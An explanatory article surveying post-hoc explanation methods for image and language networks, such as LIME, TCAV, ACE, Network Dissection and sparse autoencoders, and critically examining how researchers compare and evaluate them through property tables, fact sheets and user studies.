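# How post-hoc explanation methods for neural networks are compared and evaluated

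## What local-surrogate, concept-based and neuron-level methods do

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a neural network behaves as it does, made after training and without changing the network. People need these explanations because nobody writes down the rule a network follows. To produce an image classifier that separates zebras from horses, a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the answers are mostly right, and those numbers have no labels to show what they do.

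Local surrogates such as LIME score the parts of one input. Concept-based methods such as TCAV and ACE work with properties a person can recognise, such as "striped". Neuron-level methods such as Network Dissection attach descriptions to individual units inside the network. A photograph of a zebra standing in grass can illustrate what each method computes.

### Inside the classifier

The photograph enters the network as an array of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The network then processes these numbers in layers, which are steps of computation that each take the numbers from the step before and produce new ones. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and a neuron is the part of a layer that produces one activation.

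Most of the image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, whose neurons are grouped into channels. A channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Its output, called an activation map, is a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The word "neuron" is used loosely, and the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) also uses it for a whole convolutional filter. "Unit" is a safer word for any part of the network whose output can be read as a number.

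The network's last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and a final formula turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the zebra score is the set of rates at which that score changes with each number it depends on. The gradient with respect to the pixels gives a saliency map, which shows where a tiny change to the image would affect the score most. TCAV uses the gradient with respect to the activations of a middle layer.

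### Explaining afterwards or building for it

The alternative to explaining a network afterwards is to build a model whose workings people can read. A small decision tree is the usual example. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) calls this the intrinsic paradigm and defines it by an architectural constraint that yields the explanation. The concept bottleneck model, as Lee and colleagues describe it, is a clear example among neural networks. One layer has a neuron for each named concept, such as wing colour in a bird classifier, and the model computes its prediction from that layer. This requires training data with labels for the concepts as well as the classes.

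*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, offers a sharper test, under which a method is intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that altering them alters the output. This test doesn't settle every case, because an ordinary neuron also lies on that path, even after an outside tool has labelled it "striped". The label is post-hoc because the tool added it after the network was trained. The survey classifies some recent hybrids as intrinsic, though it notes that they don't fit the distinction cleanly because they let information bypass the interpretable parts to maintain performance.

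People disagree about whether post-hoc explanation is worth doing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain black boxes perpetuates bad practice in fields like healthcare and criminal justice, where people should use interpretable models from the start. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an intrinsically interpretable model can only learn functions that people can follow, whereas an unconstrained model may pick up other patterns, which a separate explanation function can then make intelligible.

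Much of the disagreement is over the empirical question of whether interpretable models can match the accuracy of unconstrained ones. But someone who already has a working network may not want to start again, and Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that a self-interpretable design can't be used to explain an arbitrary existing model.

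The explanation is a separate function from the network, and it can describe the network inaccurately. How accurately it does so is called its faithfulness.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one photograph

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to send pictures into the network and read the probabilities that come out, without using anything inside it.

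LIME first cuts the zebra photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Any standard algorithm works. A common one is SLIC, which clusters pixels by three colour coordinates and two position coordinates at once, so that patches are compact and tend to follow the edges of objects (Shukla, 2025, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*). If there are fifty patches, LIME then represents the photograph as a vector $x'$ of fifty ones, where a 1 means the patch is present.

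LIME then makes many masked copies of the photograph. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many patches to keep and which ones, and paints the others grey. Each copy is represented both by the vector $z'$ of ones and zeros and by the picture $z$. The network takes $z$ as input and returns a zebra probability $f(z)$.

Some copies are nearly intact and others are mostly grey, and a mostly grey picture has little bearing on what happens near the original. So each copy gets a proximity weight,

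$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original photograph $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, with one coefficient per patch, so as to make the weighted squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Fifty coefficients would be too many to take in at a glance. The full objective therefore adds a penalty $\Omega(g)$ for complexity, and the explanation is whichever simple model does best on the sum:

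$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $G$ is the family of candidate simple models. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ patches by making $\Omega$ infinite when more than $K$ coefficients are nonzero. Solving this exactly is intractable, so they first choose $K$ patches with Lasso (a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero) and then fit the weights of those patches by ordinary least squares.

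The user sees the photograph with a few patches highlighted. If the patch on the zebra's flank has a weight of 0.3, its presence adds about 0.3 to the zebra probability, according to the linear model, for pictures close to this one.

For a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME separately for each class with $K = 10$. The patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Each explanation took around ten minutes at the time.

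LIME describes an image by which patches are present or absent, which limits what it can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can capture it. There may also be no faithful linear model for LIME to find if the network's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the photograph.

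### TCAV: the direction of a concept

In a photo of a zebra, LIME can pick out the flank, but it can't separate the stripes on the flank from its shape or its position in the frame. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how the class score responds to a concept the user chooses, such as stripes.

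To define a concept such as "striped", the user collects a set of pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's classes. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used about thirty pictures from a search engine.

All these pictures go through the network as far as some chosen layer $l$. Write $a_l(x)$ for the activations there, laid out as one long list of $m$ numbers. (For a convolutional layer $m$ is width times height times the number of channels.) Each picture is now a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and one trains a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. In the notation of Yeh and colleagues, lightly adapted, that means solving

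$$\min_{c,\,b} \sum_{j} L\bigl(y_j,\; a_l(x_j)\cdot c + b\bigr),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a striped picture and 0 for a random one, and $L$ is some loss for two-way classification. The solution is a flat boundary through the space with the striped pictures mostly on one side. The vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Call it $v_C$. It is a direction, and in general it runs across many neurons at once.

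Only now does the zebra photograph come in. The class score is a function of the activations at layer $l$, say $h_{l,k}$ for class $k$. One stands at the photograph's own activations, takes a tiny step in the direction of "striped", and sees how fast the zebra score changes:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\bigl(a_l(x)+\epsilon v_C\bigr) - h_{l,k}\bigl(a_l(x)\bigr)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\bigl(a_l(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C.$$

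This is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call conceptual sensitivity. Suppose the layer has only two neurons. If the gradient of the zebra score is $(2, -1)$ and the CAV is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the sensitivity is their dot product, $1.6 - 0.6 = 1.0$. A positive sensitivity means that more "striped" raises the zebra score at this photograph, and a negative one means that it lowers the score.

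A saliency map uses the same sort of derivative as TCAV, but with respect to a pixel rather than a concept. LIME makes large, crude changes to the picture by painting whole patches grey, whereas TCAV uses an infinitesimal change to the activations, which need not correspond to any actual picture.

Kim and colleagues note that the method returns a direction, the concept activation vector (CAV), even when random pictures replace the pictures of stripes used to define the concept. To guard against meaningless CAVs, they run a statistical test on the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity to the concept.

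### ACE: concepts nobody had to choose

TCAV answers only for concepts that somebody thought to collect. If the classifier relies on the dry grass behind most zebras and the user never assembles a set of grass pictures, TCAV gives no hint of it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, built ACE to supply the candidates automatically. (Been Kim is an author of both papers.)

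ACE needs a set of images from the class, so the single zebra photograph becomes one of fifty. The published experiments use an Inception network and 100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection. In them, the software divides each image three times with SLIC, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse division tends to capture whole objects, while the finer ones capture parts and textures. Fifty images with 145 segments each produce about 7,250 segments, such as pieces of flank, ear, sky and grass.

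ACE then enlarges each fragment to the network's input size, pads it with grey, and computes its activations at one of the network's later layers. Earlier work had found that distance between activations in such layers tracks how similar two images look to people, so Ghorbani and colleagues use this distance instead of human judgement to group the fragments. They sort the fragments into 25 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and keep only the 40 nearest the centre of each cluster. This leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 fragments, so ACE discards at least 86 per cent of them.

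ACE also drops whole clusters whose fragments come from only one or a few images. One photograph with a lot of grass, for example, produces many similar fragments that cluster well, although grass may be rare in the class. ACE also removes clusters with very few members.

ACE treats each surviving cluster as a candidate concept and scores it with TCAV, using the cluster's fragments as the example set. (This follows the original paper; *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, describes the cluster's centre as the CAV.) For police vans, the high-scoring clusters included the van's tyres and the police lettering. Asphalt also formed a coherent cluster, because it appears in almost every picture of a police van, but it turned out to be unimportant.

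The clusters have no names, so someone has to look at, say, forty image segments and label them "tyre". Ghorbani and colleagues found that the clusters don't always match what a person would call one concept. For one class, they report that ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. They leave open whether the network represents the three differently.

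### Network Dissection: a word for each unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels a network's existing units with concepts, whereas TCAV starts from a concept and finds a direction for it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues built a probe dataset called Broden from several existing collections of labelled images. It covers 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and materials to objects and scenes. For most concepts, Broden has masks that mark the exact pixels where the concept occurs in each image, but its texture and scene labels cover the whole image.

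For one channel in a late layer, such as unit 200, the zebra photograph would produce an activation map, perhaps with high values over the flank. But one photograph can't show what the unit responds to in general, so Bau and colleagues run all of Broden through the network and collect the unit's values at every position. They then set a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of those values exceed.

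For each image they enlarge the coarse activation map to the resolution of the labelled masks, by smooth interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. The result is a mask $M_k(x)$ for unit $k$, in black and white like the mask $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$. One can lay the two on top of each other. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

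The numerator counts the pixels that are in both masks, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Both sums run over the whole dataset, except for images with no labels in the concept's category. If the unit's mask covers 5 million pixels, the concept's mask covers 20 million, and they share 3 million, the IoU is $3/(5+20-3)$, or about 0.14.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the unit with the highest-scoring one. For example, they might label unit 200 "striped", with an IoU of 0.14.

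A cut-off of 0.04 looks low for an overlap that could in principle reach 1, partly because of how the method works. If a unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels scored and the concept covers 10 per cent, the overlap can't exceed 0.05, even if the unit never fires outside the concept. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, as the paper more or less concedes. Other thresholds change how many units count as detectors, though the ranking of networks stays stable.

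The word assigned to a unit always comes from Broden's list. A unit that responds to a recognisable concept missing from Broden therefore scores badly, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset limits how well the method works.

### Free descriptions and learned features

Later methods use a less restricted vocabulary, and Lee and colleagues describe two for image networks. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, to compare the images that most activate a unit with the 20,000 most common English words. MILAN searches for the phrase $d$ that maximises $\log P(d \mid E) - \log P(d)$, where $E$ is the set of image regions that most activate the unit. Subtracting $\log P(d)$ penalises phrases that are likely for any image, such as "an object".

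For networks that process text, a language model can write the description of a unit. In the procedure that Bills and colleagues published in 2023, the language model reads passages on which the unit is active and writes a sentence about what they have in common. To check the sentence, the language model then uses it to predict how active the unit will be on other passages. The unit's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

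Neuron-level methods describe single units, which are often the wrong things to describe because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in several unrelated contexts. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature gets a direction that overlaps with others instead of its own neuron.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. The network under study stays frozen. Given an activation vector $x$ (here the layer's numbers, no longer a photograph), the encoder computes a coefficient for each feature and the decoder adds the features up again:

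$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of the matrix $M$ are the features $f_i$, each of them a direction in the layer's activation space. Training makes this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c\rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error. The other term sums the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. Making the coefficients tiny and the features long would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every row of $M$.

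The dictionary has more features than the layer has dimensions. For a layer with 512 dimensions, a ratio of two gives 1,024 features. Cunningham and colleagues use one matrix for both encoding and decoding, while the general form in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) has separate encoder and decoder matrices. The method doesn't depend on text. Early sparse autoencoders worked directly on images and learned features such as edges, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for. One could also train an SAE on the zebra classifier's activations.

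Like ACE's clusters, the features have no names, so a language model describes them too. GPT-4 described one of the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", which scored 0.55. It described another of the five as "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11, meaning the description did not help predict when the feature would be active.

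### Five outputs on five scales

Suppose all of this has been run on the same classifier, and the results lie side by side.

| Method | What comes out | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Up to $K$ patches of one photograph, each with a weight | Change in class probability when the patch is there instead of grey, according to the fitted linear model |
| TCAV, for one input | One sensitivity for a given photograph, concept, class and layer | Change in class score per unit step in the concept's direction |
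| ACE | Unnamed clusters of image fragments for one class, in order of importance | Share of the class's images with positive sensitivity to the cluster |
| Network Dissection | One word for each unit that passes the cut-off | Overlap between the unit's strongest activations and labelled pixels |
| SAE with written descriptions | A dictionary of directions, each with a sentence | Correlation between activations predicted from the sentence and actual ones |

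A LIME weight of 0.3, a sensitivity of 1.0 and an IoU of 0.14 have no common scale, and converting the units wouldn't help much because they measure different things. The LIME weight applies to one region of one photograph, while the sensitivity applies to stripes wherever they appear. The IoU doesn't involve the zebra score, so unit 200 may respond well to stripes even if the zebra score hardly depends on that unit. All three numbers can be correct, and a user would still need more evidence to tell whether the classifier relies on the animal or the grass.

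Shukla tried to connect LIME and TCAV. The method masks superpixels of a photograph at random, as LIME does, and records for each masked copy the network's prediction and its sensitivity to a concept such as "grassland". Two linear models then give each superpixel one coefficient for its part in the decision and another for its association with the concept. The Concept Dependency Score is the correlation between the two sets of coefficients, multiplied by the unmasked photograph's sensitivity to the concept.

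Shukla compared the combined score, an average, with the ordinary TCAV score on zebra images and took their similar pattern as a good sign. But in the thesis's table for GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, stripes have a higher TCAV score than grassland (0.78 versus 0.62) and a lower combined score (0.17 versus 0.26). Shukla's commentary on the table says stripes are highest on both. The experiment can't show which order is right, because Shukla had no independent record of what GoogLeNet relies on to classify zebras.

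## Comparing methods with a table of properties

LIME weights, TCAV sensitivities and IoU scores share no scale, so researchers mostly compare the methods by their properties. They usually do this in a table of ticks and crosses, with a column for each method and a row for each property. Papers that introduce a new method often include such a table early on, with a column for the new method.

Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared their own method with ACE, LIME, Network Dissection and SENN. Their method factorises matrices of pixels and activations to group images, pixels and neurons by the same hidden factors. SENN, a self-explaining neural network, isn't post-hoc. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, describe it as a linear model whose coefficients are functions of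 the input.

| Property | ACE | LIME | SENN | Network Dissection | Saini and Papalexakis's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unsupervised | ✗ | ✗ | Partial | ✗ | ✓ |
| Insights on inputs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Insights on neurons | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Insights on features | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Collective analysis of inputs | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Individual analysis of inputs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Partial |
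| Analysis of representation space | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

The post-hoc row separates SENN from the rest, since a SENN has to learn its concepts during training.

Saini and Papalexakis call a method "unsupervised" if it works without labels for the parts of an input. Network Dissection does not qualify because it uses the labelled pixels in Broden. They also give ACE a cross because they say it relies on annotators or supervised tools, although Parekh and colleagues describe ACE as an attempt to automate the annotation.

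The three "insights" rows concern what an explanation is about. An input here is a whole image, and a feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel. Every method has a tick for inputs, so that row is no help in choosing between them. Only Network Dissection and the new method have ticks for neurons. ACE uses a layer's activations but doesn't describe any single neuron.

Collective analysis describes many inputs at once, and individual analysis describes one. All four older methods have a tick for individual analysis and a cross for collective analysis, but the crosses are open to dispute. ACE, for example, scores a cluster by its effect across a whole class. The last row concerns which inputs lie close together in activation space, and only the new method has a tick there.

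### Ruling methods out

Someone with a working classifier can rule out SENN from the first row of the table. Someone who wants to know what unit 200 responds to can also rule out LIME and ACE. A hospital with thousands of scans but nobody to outline the tumours in them can rule out Network Dissection. These decisions take seconds and need no experiment, because each follows from how the method works.

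But this only works if the table has a row for the property that matters. Suppose a company rents access to a classifier over the internet, and can send it pictures and get back probabilities but can't see its activations. Of the post-hoc methods in the table, only LIME would work. Saini and Papalexakis have no row for whether a method works without access to activations, and their own method would not, because it needs the activations of internal layers.

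They say openly that they chose the rows to "help us highlight the differences" between their work and the most closely related work. Their method has the only full tick in three of the eight rows. They also chose the columns, which leave out TCAV even though they discuss it in the text and use it to validate their own results.

Two tables from 2024 follow the same pattern with different rows. Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024), in *MCPNet*, introduced an image classifier that draws its explanations from several layers of the network. Their table has four rows:

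- whether the explanation is post-hoc or built in
- whether it covers one level of the network or several
- whether the method works without concept labels
- whether it leaves the model unmodified

MCPNet is the only method in the table that covers several levels, and it comes out best on every row.

*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol et al., 2024) introduces a network that switches on only a few features, or groups of features, for each input. The paper compares methods by granularity, source of features or concepts, faithfulness, sparsity and coverage (whether the explanation includes everything the model used). In this comparison, only InterpretCC combines "guaranteed" faithfulness with sparse explanations and full coverage.

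All three tables include, in some form, the need for human labels and the difference between post-hoc and built-in explanation. Saini and Papalexakis treat being post-hoc as an advantage because it lets people explain a network they already have, but Wang and colleagues consider it a drawback because an explanation made afterwards may not match how the model decided.

None of this requires bad faith. Researchers who see a gap in the existing methods build a new one to fill it, and their table shows the gap as they see it. The table is therefore a reasonable statement of their aims but a poor way to find out which method is better.

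Authors with no method to promote also disagree about which properties to include. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than fifty surveys of the field in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found that each of the works with the most detailed lists of properties included some that were missing from the others.

### What a tick hides

Many of these properties come in degrees, which a tick or a cross can't show. Network Dissection needs a large collection of labelled images and ACE needs only a few dozen images of the class, yet both get a cross for "unsupervised". Wang and colleagues ran into this problem and added footnotes to two of their twenty cells. One concerns TCAV, which gets a cross for needing concept labels, although it needs only two sets of example pictures. The other limits the tick for CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts by factorising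 activations, to activations that are never negative.

Other cells depend on how the authors read the property:

- **LIME, "unsupervised".** Saini and Papalexakis give it a cross, although it needs no labels. Their complaint in the text is that LIME can't discover abstract concepts, which is a different shortcoming.
- **LIME, "sparse".** Swamy and colleagues enter "not sparse", although Ribeiro and colleagues limit an image explanation to $K$ patches. The entry makes sense only because Swamy and colleagues define sparsity by how many features the model uses, rather than how many the explanation shows.
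- **TCAV, stage.** Wang and colleagues class it as post-hoc. Swamy and colleagues class it as "in-hoc", a category that includes methods that read a model's gradients while it runs.
- **MCPNet, "without modifying models".** Wang and colleagues give their own method a tick because it adds no modules to the network. But MCPNet removes the network's final layer and trains the rest with two new loss functions.

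The most serious omission from Saini and Papalexakis's table is whether a method's explanations are true. A program that draws a random heat map over any photograph would earn five of the eight ticks, one more than LIME, because it is post-hoc, needs no labels, and returns something about the input, about its pixels and about each image individually. It is fair to object that a random map gives no *insight*, but then each method would have to be tested for insight before the cell was filled in. Saini and Papalexakis justify their entries by how the methods are designed. A method that highlighted different patches on every run would also keep its ticks, as would one that no user had found helpful.

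Swamy and colleagues include a column for faithfulness, but they also fill it in from each method's design. They reason that LIME approximates what the model finds important and therefore can't be faithful, so LIME gets "approximation" whether its linear model fits the network closely or badly. InterpretCC gets "guaranteed" because the part that makes the prediction receives only the selected features. However, another part of the network receives all the features and selects among them, so a feature that isn't selected can still change the prediction by affecting which others are.

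### Fact sheets

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed a fixed list of properties for every method. They collected criteria that other authors had proposed or implicitly relied on, and arranged them as 36 requirements in five dimensions.

The functional requirements cover which models and data a method accepts, how much computing it needs, and whether it explains one prediction or the whole model. An engineer can use them to decide whether the method suits a task at all. The operational requirements include the intended audience and whether the user can interact with the explanation. The usability requirements include soundness (how truthful the explanation is about the model), completeness (how far it generalises beyond the case that produced it) and parsimony. Sokol and Flach's safety requirements address whether explanations leak information about the model or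 its training data, and whether the same input always gets the same explanation. The validation requirements cover user studies and synthetic experiments.

Sokol and Flach's sheet for LIME includes details that a tick in a table would leave out. LIME is model-agnostic in principle, but the official software fits a linear regression, so a classifier has to output probabilities and not just a class. For tabular data, the software sorts values into bins, such as ages 15 to 18, and then draws random values from within the bins. This spreads the samples across the whole dataset more than around the case being explained. The proximity weights compensate for this, but the random draws add noise. Readers could not work out these details from LIME's equations, so Sokol and Flach want each sheet to specify whether it describes the algorithm or an implementation.

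Under safety, they note that LIME's explanations may be unstable. Because the masking is random, two runs on the zebra photograph can produce different weights, and the division into patches may also vary. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable. With enough samples, the differences might become too small to notice, but LIME provides no minimum number of samples that would guarantee this.

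In the sheet's entry on soundness, Sokol and Flach give no numbers but recommend measuring the squared error between LIME's linear model and the network around the input, around the nearest point where the network's decision changes, and over the whole dataset. Under validation, they list three user studies and three simulated experiments, all from the original LIME paper.

By 2020 other researchers had reported that LIME's explanations were unstable and not always local. Sokol and Flach argue that a list of properties like theirs could have prevented some of these problems. That's plausible for stability, since their sheet has an entry for it that an inventor would have to fill in. But they expect inventors and the engineers who implement the methods to write most of the sheets, and these people have an interest in promoting the methods they describe.

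A reader can't add up the entries in the table to get a total score. Sokol and Flach say that many of the requirements conflict and that their importance depends on the application. For example, a shorter explanation is easier to understand but usually leaves more out.

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, found the sheets hard to use for choosing a method. "Privacy", for example, could mean hiding the model, hiding certain people's records or hiding certain features. An entry that covers all three meanings is too vague for a particular case, but an entry written for one case doesn't help with others. A need may also depend on several properties of a method, and one property may serve several needs.

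Vermeire and colleagues' solution uses an "ID card" that describes only the method and a separate card, filled in with the help of a questionnaire, that describes what a particular group of people needs. An expert then has to match the two by hand. The researchers don't think a general rule for the matching exists, and they were still interviewing users to test the procedure when they published.

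### Twelve properties to measure

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, split the quality of an explanation into twelve properties and collected ways to measure them. They consider each property a matter of degree and object to treating interpretability as something a method either has or lacks. They call the set Co-12 because each property's name begins with "Co". The first six rows below concern the content of an explanation, the next three its presentation, and the last three its user.

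| Property | Meaning | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the network | Scramble the network's parameters and check that the explanation changes |
| Completeness | It covers much of the network's behaviour | Give the network only the highlighted parts and check that its decision stays the same |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Compare explanations for two networks that always give the same outputs |
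| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Alter the input slightly and compare |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes this outcome from others | Check that another class gets a different explanation |
| Covariate complexity | Its terms make sense to people | Check how consistently each term matches one known concept |
| Compactness | It is short | Count the features in it |
| Composition | Its format is clear | Compare a generated example with real ones for realism |
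| Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty | Check the accuracy of that measure |
| Context | It fits the user's needs | Estimate how hard it would be to act on its advice |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already know | Compare it with the explanation an expert would expect |
| Controllability | The user can influence it | Measure how much it improves after feedback |

The list separates correctness and coherence, two properties that people easily confuse. If the zebra classifier relies on dry grass, a heat map that highlights the stripes looks right but is false. A correct map would highlight the grass, which looks wrong, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the classifier or the explanation method was at fault.

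Some of the scores from the methods themselves fit into this scheme. Network Dissection's IoU, for example, belongs under covariate complexity rather than correctness.

LIME's squared error is harder to classify. Sokol and Flach treat agreement between the simple model's outputs and the network's as a measure of soundness, and so of truthfulness. Nauta and colleagues count the same agreement towards completeness only. Their classification is more careful, because two models can produce the same outputs through different computations. A linear model could match the zebra probabilities on every masked copy without showing how the network computes them.

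Longer and more systematic lists haven't ended the disagreement over rows. Nauta and colleagues leave out running time, on the grounds that it doesn't directly affect the quality of an explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, make efficiency one of their seven criteria. They found 362 publications with relevant metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, so the field has no shortage of ways to measure. (They compare their review with thirty others in a table that includes columns of ticks. Their own review is in the top row.)

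### How often researchers test their explanations

Nauta and colleagues also surveyed how researchers evaluate new methods. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58 per cent, and a user study in 22 per cent. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about one in twenty of all 312 papers.

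Most of the papers that measured something covered only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one, often coherence, where a good score means that the explanation matched expectations. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20 per cent.

A more recent count is far lower. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Of these, 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original total, reported tests of the explanations on people.

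That figure is almost certainly too low. The search looks for "user" or "human" followed by "experiment", "test", "trial", "feedback" or a few similar words, but not "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only "a user study", as InterpretCC's does. Suh and colleagues answer such concerns by saying that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. But Nauta and colleagues found 22 per cent, about thirty times the original figure. Some of the gap must come from the different samples, since papers that introduce methods at leading conferences aren't typical of everything in Scopus. The two counts can't show whether practice has improved or worsened since 2020.

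Older figures also still circulate. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers in which only 5 per cent focused on evaluation in any depth. This appears to be a 2018 count, which Nauta and colleagues had already compared with their own higher figures.

Medicine has many user studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 41 quantitative studies, 10 qualitative studies and 31 that used both methods. The quantitative studies measured about four properties on average, and those that used both methods measured almost seven.

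The studies Suh and colleagues read were often weaker than that. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Some compared their explanation with an obviously worse one, or just asked participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no.

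## How much human labelling a method needs

In machine learning, "unsupervised" usually means learning from data without labels, but an explanation method can rely on human labelling or other outside help in several ways. It may need images sorted by class, a set of examples for each concept, or a probe dataset in which people have already labelled many concepts. It may also need a separate tool to cut images into pieces, or a person or language model to name what it finds.

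| Method | Data it needs | Labels in the data | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One input | None | None needed, since the user sees patches of the photograph |
| TCAV | Images of the class, examples of the concept, random images | The class, and whether an image shows the concept | The user, before the analysis |
| ACE | Images of the class | The class | The user, after the analysis |
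| Network Dissection | A probe dataset such as Broden | Over a thousand concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel | The probe dataset |
| SAE | A large collection of text or images | None | Usually a language model, after training |

ACE also needs a segmentation algorithm, as does LIME when it explains images.

The labelling work for TCAV varies a lot with the concept. Anyone can collect thirty pictures of striped things in a few minutes, but collecting thirty scans of a rare tumour requires a specialist.

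### Whether ACE is supervised

Saini and Papalexakis count ACE as supervised because it uses "existing algorithms or manual annotation" to assemble its concepts. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call a method supervised if it requires images with concept annotations. ACE is unsupervised by that definition, and they group it with CRAFT and SAEs.

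Kumar and Ahuja's usage fits ACE better. The published version of ACE uses no annotators, and its segmentation algorithm, SLIC, doesn't learn from labels, so "supervised" describes SLIC only loosely.

The complaint is still partly right, because ACE's candidate concepts come from outside the network. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that SLIC divides the image without regard to what the network has learned, and conclude that ACE explains image regions rather than internal concepts. That conclusion is a little strong, since ACE does use the network's activations to group the pieces. The user's choice of images also matters, because ACE can't find a concept that none of them contains, as Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) note in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*. So even when a method needs no labelling, its concepts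 may not come from the network alone.

### Factorising activations without labels

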